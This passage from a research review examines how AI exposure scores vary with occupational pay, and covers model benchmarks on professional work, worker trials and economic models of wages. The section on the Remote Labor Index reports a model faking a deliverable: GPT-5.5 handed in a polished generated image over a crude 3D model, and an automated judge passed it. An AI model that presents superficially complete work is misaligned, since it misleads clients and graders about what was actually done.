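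The researchers also varied the context they gave the models. The context consisted of news and research passages about AI, information about working conditions, and instructions to split each task into steps and rate it by the part that takes most of the time. Combining the context and calibration options produced four versions of the index. The table shows average exposure for American workers, divided into five equal groups by the median wage of their occupation.

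| Wage group | 2023 ratings | No context | No context, calibrated | Context | Context, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth ($24,000–30,000) | 0.177 | 0.257 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| Second ($30,000–38,000) | 0.309 | 0.398 | 0.303 | 0.251 | 0.205 |
| Third ($38,000–49,000) | 0.332 | 0.361 | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.222 |
| Fourth ($49,000–77,000) | 0.437 | 0.619 | 0.511 | 0.413 | 0.349 |
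| Highest fifth ($77,000–202,000) | 0.498 | 0.734 | 0.640 | 0.493 | 0.418 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The best-paid fifth is the most exposed in every column, so none of these choices reverses the gradient. But which column is steepest depends on whether the top and bottom fifths are compared by difference or by ratio. The calibrated version without context has the largest difference, while the calibrated version with context has the largest ratio and almost the smallest difference. Lowering both ends by a similar amount leaves the difference almost unchanged but raises the ratio. A claim that one index has a steeper gradient than another is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which comparison it uses.

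Exposure rises mostly between the first and second wage fifths and between the third and fourth. It barely rises between the second and third, and it falls there when the measure leaves out context. This pattern is closer to two steps than to a steady rise, as one might expect if exposure mainly separates office jobs from other jobs.

The choice matters most when a policy uses a cut-off. In the 2023 ratings, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5, compared with 0.5% in the calibrated version with context. For the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme that applied this cut-off to the newer scores would therefore reach very few of the roughly 25 million workers in the lowest-paid fifth. The highest-paid fifth has the largest share above the cut-off in the calibrated version, but in the 2023 ratings the second-highest-paid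 fifth does, at 40.8%.

Calibration doesn't cause all of this change, because the models and instructions also differ from those of 2023. Comparing the two versions that include context isolates the effect of calibration on average exposure. It lowers exposure by about a third in the lowest-paid fifth and by about 15% in the highest-paid fifth.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* warns that this may reflect who uses Claude. If care workers rarely use Claude, their tasks will show no usage whether or not AI could help with them. The paper therefore recommends the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do. But that version relies on news mainly from business and technology outlets, which report much more on AI in offices than in kitchens or on building sites. Both the usage data and the news coverage could make low-paid work look less exposed than it is.

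### When nine models rate the same jobs

Most exposure studies use a single language model to rate exposure. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models the same British tasks and instructions. Across the models, average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

The models' rankings of jobs agreed much better. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. The correlation with wages depends on how scores compare with one another, not on their absolute size. If one model's scores were half another's, both would have the same correlation with pay, but very different numbers of jobs would score above 0.5. All nine models also placed the two higher-skilled groups of British workers at least 31 percentile points above the two lower-skilled ones.

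Henseke and colleagues also tested what makes ratings change. The next table shows how consistently a single rating ranks the 1,100 task-occupation combinations, where 1 means perfect consistency.

| What changed between ratings | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Nothing except chance (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Nothing except chance (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
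| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 |

Running the same model again therefore shows little of the uncertainty. Replacing one Google model with another changed the ranking of tasks about as much as switching to a different company's model. Averaging all nine models raised consistency from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96.

Raising the threshold for exposure from 25% to 50% of task time reduced the share of jobs that one model rated above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but the order of jobs stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across workers. Using the original instructions from Eloundou and colleagues, which require a single category instead of a probability for each category, changed the order more. The resulting ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with the same model's ratings under the British instructions, lower than between any two of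 the nine models.

Henseke and colleagues ran every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores. They reported the range of results and a combined estimate whose margin of error includes the disagreement among the models. For example, they estimated how much more likely workers are to report using AI when their exposure is one interquartile range higher (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The nine estimates ranged from 18.6 to 25.0 percentage points, with an average of 22.6.

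Surveying a sample of workers contributed 2.7 points of uncertainty, and disagreement between models contributed 2.0. The total is √(2.7² + 2.0²), or about 3.4 points. With a single rater, the reported uncertainty would have been about 2.7 points, which is too low.

Disagreement between raters accounts for only about 5% of the uncertainty in the team's analysis of pay, but 98% in an analysis of job advertisements that takes remote work into account. In the second analysis, seven models' scores gave a clear positive result and two gave a slightly negative one. There were so many advertisements that almost no other uncertainty remained. A large dataset does not protect against a doubtful exposure score, and may make the problem harder to notice.

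Henseke and colleagues caution that the nine models they chose are not a random sample of possible raters, so the combined margin is only a practical summary. It also doesn't account for mistakes that all nine models make.

### Old scores in new studies

Researchers still use the 2023 ratings in 2026. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dated October 2026, uses them for its main analysis, though it repeats the analysis with other scores. Yet the same paper notes that the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. *Who Counts as Exposed?* says the ratings are still used partly because nobody designed the 2023 exercise to be repeated. That paper's own index can be updated on a schedule, with a dated release each time.

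The new ratings don't clearly show that three years of progress in AI have made the 2023 scores too low. Without context, the seven models gave the average task a score of 0.465, a third higher than the 0.348 from 2023. With context, their average was 0.311, lower than in 2023. Changing the instructions therefore made a bigger difference than the gap between either average and the 2023 score. All seven raters were also fairly small models judging what larger systems could do, which may have made their scores too low.

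Of the tasks that GPT-4 rated as needing extra software, the calibrated index now counts 18% as exposed to AI alone and 41% as not exposed, and leaves the rest in between. It raised the exposure rating for preparing legal briefs and lowered it for presenting a case to a jury. Some of the 2023 ratings look like mistakes, such as GPT-4's rating that a chatbot alone could halve the time flight attendants need to announce delays and firefighters need to report on a fire by radio.

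In the calibrated index, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Of 22 broad occupational groups, only the legal group and the business and finance group scored higher than in 2023. Office support and healthcare practitioners were among the groups that fell the most. These changes strengthen the case that some specialists are more exposed than clerks, but weaken the case that doctors are.

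They are not necessarily corrections. The calibrated index gives a score of zero, meaning unexposed, to almost a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude usage, including documenting patients' medical histories. That score looks wrong for some of these tasks, even though people can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes.

Microsoft's scores from 2024 have also become dated. Tomlinson and colleagues single out the later development of AI agents, which can carry out longer pieces of work, as especially important. Re-rating has its own problem, because newer models are trained on text about how people use AI. Henseke and colleagues point out that such a model's ratings might partly reflect what people already do with AI rather than what it could do.

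### What task lists and averages leave out

All of these scores add up separate tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the "connecting glue" between tasks is also part of a worker's value. A project manager may write a schedule, call a supplier and calm a client, and the phone call may change what goes into the schedule. A task list would record these three tasks but not the work of keeping them consistent. If well-paid jobs involve more of this coordination, as seems likely for managers, task lists will overstate their exposure compared with that of simpler jobs. None of the scores measures coordination, so the size of the error is unknown.

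Task lists can also leave out much of the working day. Henseke and colleagues estimate that the 44 activities in the British survey cover about a third of working hours, ranging from 17% to 46% across occupational groups. To build their index, they assume that the remaining hours are as exposed as the ones covered.

They tested the assumption that the missing hours are as exposed as the rest by checking how often the index ranks a randomly chosen AI user above a randomly chosen non-user. It does so 72% of the time under this assumption, 66% if the missing hours count as completely unexposed, and 52% if they count as fully exposed. Chance would give 50%. The first assumption is therefore the best of the three, but it is still an assumption about most of the working week.

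Averages for whole occupations also can't show whether a junior lawyer who reviews documents is more exposed than a partner who argues in court.

The British index scores workers individually, which gives some idea of how much occupational averages hide. Graduates rank 25.3 percentile points higher in exposure than people with only secondary education, but the gap within the same detailed occupation is only 2.7 points. Exposure by this measure depends mostly on occupation, which suggests that averages don't lose much. However, the nine models rated tasks for only 25 broad occupational groups, so the scores of two workers in the same group differ only by how important they said each activity was. If a partner and a junior both call reading documents essential but read them for different purposes, the index won't capture the difference.

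### Noise, bias and the case for the measures

Errors in an exposure score that are unrelated to pay pull its correlation with wages towards zero. The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. If the true correlation is 0.50, one rater with a reliability of 0.75 would produce about 0.43, and the average of nine such raters, which has a reliability of 0.96, would produce about 0.49. Random variation between a model's runs has this effect. So do mistakes in matching conversations to work activities, provided they are equally common in low-paid and well-paid work. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging more ratings.

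Averaging doesn't help when the errors differ by pay, as they do when a measure is calibrated to Claude's users or relies on news about office technology. Counting exposure that depends on software that doesn't exist yet also changes the wage gradient systematically, though this is more a choice of definition than an error.

The hardest bias to assess is one that all the models share. They were trained on many of the same articles, including predictions that AI will transform professional work, and their ratings may reflect those predictions. Henseke and colleagues explain that nine models with the same bias would agree with one another. Even close agreement between models therefore can't rule out a shared bias. If the models all overstate AI's effect on professional work relative to other work, the measured gradient is too steep.

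Human ratings offer some support for the model-based measures. The exposure ratings that people gave in 2023 were also higher for better-paid jobs, and the British index correlates almost equally with those ratings (0.758) and GPT-4's (0.753). If the index agreed with earlier work mainly because language models give similar ratings, we would expect it to match GPT-4's ratings more closely than the human ones.

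The scores also predict who uses AI. In the first half of 2024, an estimated 47% of British workers in the most exposed fifth used AI software at work, compared with 7% in the least exposed fifth. About two thirds of the relationship between exposure and AI use remained after Henseke and colleagues allowed for other workplace technology, so the index measures more than who works with computers. It didn't predict the use of automated machinery, which is a good sign for a measure of exposure to language models. Workers may have read the same articles the models were trained on, which could make them quicker to describe some software as AI. Records of Claude conversations don't depend on workers' descriptions, and they show that, within occupations, people more often brought Claude the tasks with higher ratings.

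The 2023 ratings are much better at telling office work from physical work than at telling one office task from another. *Who Counts as Exposed?* tested how often they rank a task with recorded Claude usage above one without. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed, they did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the four versions of the new index did so 64% to 67% of the time. In a separate test with Microsoft's list of physical tasks, the 2023 ratings placed non-physical tasks above physical ones about 82% of the time.

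## Tests of models on professional tasks and trials with workers

Exposure scores show little about how good a model's work is. Since 2025, several organisations have given models whole professional assignments and asked people to judge the results. Other researchers have given AI to workers and measured what changed. Nearly all of these studies cover office and computer work, so they can compare specialists with clerks but not with manual workers.

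### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of experienced professionals. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, and looked within each for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. GPT-4o classified every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

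Total pay is average pay multiplied by the number of workers, so a low-paid occupation can qualify if it employs enough people. The list includes lawyers and financial managers, but also customer service representatives, medical secretaries and rental clerks. It includes no cleaners, builders or machine operators. Registered nurses qualify, but the test leaves out the physical part of their job.

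Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and experts graded the models on 220 of them, five per occupation.

The graders worked in the same occupation as the task's author. They ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and graders may have recognised other models by their style. Two experts who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

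### What the first results showed

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Other experts then reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of these losing attempts bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic.

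GDPval's test conditions favoured the models. The requests contained all the necessary context, and no task required a conversation, proprietary software or much tacit knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Finding out what a client needs is a large part of many specialists' work, so GDPval probably understates specialists' advantage over the models.

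A model that often loses can still save an expert time, depending on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an expert asks a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

Time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

An expert who tries the model first has to wait for its work, review it, and do the task alone if the work isn't good enough. On average, the task took an expert 404 minutes alone, and the review took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the human product 39% of the time, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert about 12% faster. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 464 minutes, which is longer than the expert would take alone.

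On these figures, using a model is worthwhile only if it wins at least about 28% of the time. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be very costly in fields such as medicine.

Models have improved greatly since then. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI calls the model state of the art on professional work. It also says the model can take over tasks such as filling in online forms and updating customer records, which clerks do more than specialists. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis says it still has its own version of GDPval but keeps it outside its main index, which uses other tests of knowledge work.

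### Complete paid projects

GDPval's tasks are pieces of a job, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could complete whole commissions. The researchers collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. They excluded physical work and projects that needed contact with other people. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

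In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, nearly twice the score of Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

Some failures were hard to see. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been rendered from was crude and untextured. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%, partly because detecting this kind of fake requires opening the file in professional software and inspecting it.

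GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count a model's work as a success if it is at least as good as the professional's. Their first results appeared within weeks of each other, but the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval tasks were worth about $54 an hour at American median wages, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index averaged about $22 an hour. The models did far better on the better-paid work, probably because more of that work was documents and less of it was animations, audio and 3D designs.

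### Newer tests of specialist work

More recent tests focus on specialised fields, and models' scores on them vary widely. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *GDPx* covers 11 fields in which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading.

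| Test | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch employees' tasks | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
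| GDPx | 11 specialised fields | 12% (early November 2026) |

These percentages aren't comparable, because each test has its own tasks and standard of success. Epoch's 65% is the average share of its grading criteria that were met, so a model can score well and still leave out something essential. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

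In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing work by its share of GDP, and argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of the most expensive models. Their test therefore leaves out government and real estate. If AI companies reason the same way, they will aim their best models at the work of well-paid specialists first, because replacing or speeding up an hour of it saves the most money. Choosing test fields this way also means that most of the evidence on what models can do comes from those specialists' work, with little from other jobs.

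### How long a task models can complete

Software tasks allow a more continuous measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or can do everything a programmer does in half a day.

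The longest horizon for any model was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

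The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation with several assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

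Outside software, the length of a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. On GDPval, however, models did best on tasks of under two hours.

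Models still have weak judgement, even in the field where they are strongest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder when the quality of an answer is a matter of opinion or takes years to establish. Experienced specialists probably have more of an advantage in work that is hard to check than in producing a correct spreadsheet.

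### Who gains when workers get AI

In most jobs, people use AI and remain responsible for the result. Steele and Cruz summarise two early studies of such work. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave a random subset of 453 marketers and grant writers access to ChatGPT. Those with access wrote faster and better and enjoyed the work more, and the weaker writers benefited most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 call-centre agents. Agents who received AI-generated suggestions for what to tell customers solved 14% more problems per hour, and less skilled agents again gained more.

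The likely reason is that the AI supplied what the weaker workers lacked. For example, a new agent gets an answer that an experienced colleague already knows. But both studies covered fairly short, self-contained tasks, and neither shows what happens when a job requires people to notice that the AI is wrong.

A later trial, by contrast, found that AI slowed experts down. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took about 19% longer with it, although they believed it had made them faster. This fits the idea that experts gain least, but the trial included no novices for comparison, and the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

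The formula for checking a model's work helps explain why the pattern could change as models improve. In an invented example, an expert needs 300 minutes to do a task alone and 60 to review a model's draft, while a novice needs 600 and 90. A moderately good model meets the expert's standard 30% of the time and beats what the novice could do 60% of the time. A very good model does each 90% of the time. The example leaves out the model's working time, which is short.

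| | Expert | Novice | Novice's time relative to expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 300 minutes | 600 minutes | 2.0 |
| Moderately good model | 60 + 0.7 × 300 = 270 | 90 + 0.4 × 600 = 330 | 1.2 |
| Very good model | 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 | 90 + 0.1 × 600 = 150 | 1.7 |

The moderately good model nearly closes the relative gap between the novice and the expert, because it mostly replaces the novice's slow work. With the very good model, most of the remaining work is checking, which the expert does faster, so the relative gap widens again, though the difference stays at 60 minutes. The example assumes that the novice recognises a bad draft. A novice who would have accepted GPT-5.5's fake bathroom would finish sooner and deliver worse work.

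Some freelancers already do much more checking than before. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, describes translators who correct machine translations and programmers who review generated code, and argues that salaried workers will follow. Rajpal worries that people lose skills they no longer practise. If novices learn to check work by first producing it themselves, AI could help them today but leave fewer able to become experts.

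### More code but not necessarily more software

In programming, completing tasks faster doesn't always increase finished work by the same amount. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The number per developer nearly doubled, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise.

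AI explains only part of the increase. In a version of the analysis that includes months without output, adopting AI raised a developer's monthly total by about 27%. Output kept growing as developers used AI more, but He and colleagues treat this as an association, since busy developers may use AI more. The company's target may also have encouraged people to split their work into smaller pull requests.

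Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%, so spending on the tools per developer grew at least 17-fold. These figures omit one of the tools and the time people spent on review. The added spending leaves employers with less money to share with developers, unless the extra code brings in more revenue.

The additional code may not lead to more finished software, because companies also have to decide what to build, review and test the changes, and talk to customers.

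Suppose coding takes 40% of the time behind a release. If AI makes coding twice as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.4/2, or 80% of what it was. The same team can then release only 25% more software. These figures are invented, but a large unautomated part limits the productivity gain in any job in a similar way.

This limit partly protects programmers, because companies still need people for the slower steps. It may protect senior programmers more than junior ones, who usually write more of the routine code, but only hiring records can show whether young programmers have lost jobs.

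### Why experts could earn less without being replaced

If AI narrows the gap between experts and novices, clients have less reason to pay extra for an expert. In the invented example, the expert works twice as fast as the novice without AI. If the novice charges $30 an hour, a client who cares only about the cost of the finished task would pay the expert up to $60 an hour. With the moderately good model, the expert is only 1.22 times as fast, so the client would pay at most about $37. The expert still has work and is more productive than before, but their hourly rate has fallen by more than a third.

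Steele and Cruz cite an example from the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues, in which satellite navigation made it possible to drive for Uber without knowing the city's streets. For drivers who had memorised the map, their skill was no longer scarce. Whether the same happens in law or accounting depends on which tasks AI takes over and how much more of the service people buy when it gets cheaper.

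Freelancing is a good place to look for early signs because clients choose and pay for each job separately. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

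Clients would behave this way if they thought anyone with AI could do a decent job. But they might also have stopped trusting the profiles, since AI lets every applicant write a polished one. Real expertise could then be worth as much as before but harder to recognise, which would still hurt the experts who depend on such platforms. Salaried specialists are less exposed to this competition because their employers know their work and rarely compare them with dozens of cheaper applicants.

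## Why exposure does not settle what happens to pay

If AI halves the time a specialist needs for a piece of work, the specialist may earn more, earn less or lose the job. The outcome depends on how much more of the work customers buy once it gets cheaper, which tasks remain for people, and how many other people can do those tasks. Exposure scores contain almost none of this information, so two occupations with the same score can fare very differently.

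### Cheaper work and how much more of it people buy

Economists usually analyse automation with a task model. In the version *AI and jobs* describes, firms divide tasks between people and machines. When machines get better or cheaper, firms move tasks to them, and people spend fewer hours on those tasks. Workers can make up for the lost hours by putting the time into their remaining tasks, and lower prices can also make up for them by attracting more customers.

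Suppose an accounting firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year. Each takes 10 hours at $50 an hour, so a return costs $500 and the firm needs 10,000 hours of work. AI then does half the work on each return at almost no cost, and competition forces the firm to cut its price to $250. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

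| | Weak response (elasticity 0.5) | Strong response (elasticity 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns sold | 1,414 | 2,828 |
| Hours per return | 5 | 5 |
| Total hours of work | 7,071 | 14,142 |
| Change in hours | −29% | +41% |

The accountants are equally exposed in both columns. The weak demand response is more realistic for tax returns, since most people need only one a year. Demand for software or legal advice may respond more strongly, because many people who could use them don't buy them at today's prices.

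In this example, total hours stay the same if the elasticity is 1. If the AI costs $100 per return, the price falls only to $350, but the hours per return still halve. To keep total hours the same, sales would have to double after a 30% price cut, which takes an elasticity of about 1.9. Expensive AI is therefore worse for these accountants than cheap AI, provided the firm adopts it. A firm with little competition might also leave its price at $500, sell no more returns and need half the hours.

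Fewer hours in an occupation don't necessarily mean much lower pay, because some workers can move to other jobs. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, combine these forces in one formula. In a simplified version of their model, when technology lowers the cost of an occupation's output relative to another's, its relative wage changes as follows:

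Change in relative wage = change in relative cost × (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)

Here σ is how readily employers replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper, ψ is how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and κ is how easily workers move between occupations. Suppose the cost of machines falls by 10%, σ is 3 and κ is 2. If ψ is 1, the relative wage falls by about 10% × 2/4, or 5%. If ψ is 4, it rises by about 2.5%. So whether the relative wage rises or falls depends on whether the replacement of workers or the extra demand from lower prices is stronger.

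Pay falls less when workers can change occupations more easily. With κ, which measures this mobility, at 8 instead of 2, the 5% fall shrinks to 2%. But workers who leave compete for jobs in other occupations, which holds down pay there too. Carpena and Galle call these ripple effects and estimate that they would be substantial in less exposed occupations. They also find that workers tend to become less mobile with age, so older people in an exposed occupation would probably find it harder to escape a fall in pay.

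### Expert tasks and simple tasks

Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions. The lecture slides *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) list median annual earnings of $137,380 for controllers and $36,370 for guards. Almost any adult could learn a crossing guard's job quickly, while few people are qualified to direct aircraft.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) build a theory of automation on this difference. They assume that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the other way round. They also assume that a job's tasks can't be divided among workers, so anyone who takes the job must be able to do the hardest task that machines haven't taken over.

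If machines take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, and the added competition lowers pay. If machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. In both cases pay and employment move in opposite directions, whereas in the tax example a fall in demand would tend to reduce both.

Their main example is a pair of clerical occupations. Both involved routine work that computers could take over, so a forecast based on how routine the work was would have been similar for both. The table shows what happened in the United States, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

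| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with problems such as accounts that don't match. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, so inventory clerks mainly counted and stocked goods. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more.

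Another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks' employment, as Autor and Thompson concede, is that higher productivity met all the demand for bookkeeping. They exclude this from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. But meeting all the demand would normally lower pay too, unless the clerks who left were mostly the lowest-paid.

Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong mainly to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with about 18% higher pay. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment.

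At a given level of expertise, occupations with 10% more tasks gained about 3% in pay and 14% in employment. Expertise accounted for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remained after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation.

Exposure scores don't record whether the exposed tasks are the ones that require expertise, and the same task can be expert work for one person but routine for another. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of basic programming, which is the main skill employers pay junior engineers for but a chore for senior engineers, who would have more time for design if AI did it. Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise for senior engineers and fall for beginners, although there may be more jobs for beginners because more people could do the work.

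In Autor and Thompson's medical example, doctors' pay may fall if AI can diagnose complex conditions, because diagnosis would no longer be scarce. Nurse practitioners, who are paid less and are often not allowed to make such diagnoses today, could take on more of this work and earn more. The rules on who may treat patients would have to change first, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to resist that.

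AI can also lower the expertise a task requires without taking it over. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) therefore distinguish AI that speeds up tasks from AI that simplifies them and AI that automates them. The beta score can't separate the three, because it measures only whether AI can halve the time a task takes. Simplifying a task opens the job to more people, as satellite navigation did for taxi driving. This effect is consistent with the trials in which novices gained most from AI.

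Automation can lower pay in an occupation at one stage and raise it at another. Inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, which became easier to enter and paid less. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. Autor and Thompson think the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

### Exposure in one task or in all of them

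Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested the task model on publicly traded American companies between 2014 and 2023, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements. They extracted about a million uses of AI, such as forecasting fraud in car loans, from the project descriptions in the profiles of employees who build AI systems. They counted an O\*NET task as exposed if its description was unusually similar to one of these uses. The measure therefore covers AI that a particular company had built, rather than what AI might do in principle.

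Average exposure rose with pay, peaked near the 90th percentile and then fell, much as it does on several other measures. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, companies' demand for the related skills fell by about 2% over five years, compared with other tasks in the same occupation, company and year. This is good evidence that AI replaced some human work on exposed tasks.

Whether an occupation shrinks depends partly on how its exposure is spread across tasks. Two jobs with four equally important tasks each can both have an average exposure of 0.25. In the first, a chatbot does a quarter of every task. In the second, software does all of one task, filing expense reports, and none of the other three.

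Hampole and colleagues measure concentration as the variance of exposure across tasks. It is 0 in the first job and (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.19, in the second. The second worker can spend the time saved on the three tasks that AI doesn't do, while the first has no such task to move to because every part of the job is exposed to AI.

The data fit this account. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure lowered an occupation's share of its company's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%.

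Companies that adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Hampole and colleagues used the fact that companies tend to keep hiring from the same universities. If those universities later produced many AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for the company, regardless of its prospects. When the researchers left out the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, along with the biggest AI employers and high-tech industries, the estimates shrank somewhat but remained clear.

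Average exposure alone would have reduced the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7% over five years. But their exposure was more concentrated, and these occupations were more common in companies that adopted AI and grew faster. With all three effects combined, their share rose by about 3%. Employment shares across the middle 60% of the pay scale were essentially unchanged.

Food preparation and serving occupations, the lowest-paid group in the study, lost 4.6% of their employment share despite their low exposure. This was mostly because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than companies that did. Business and financial occupations, which were much more exposed, lost 2.2%.

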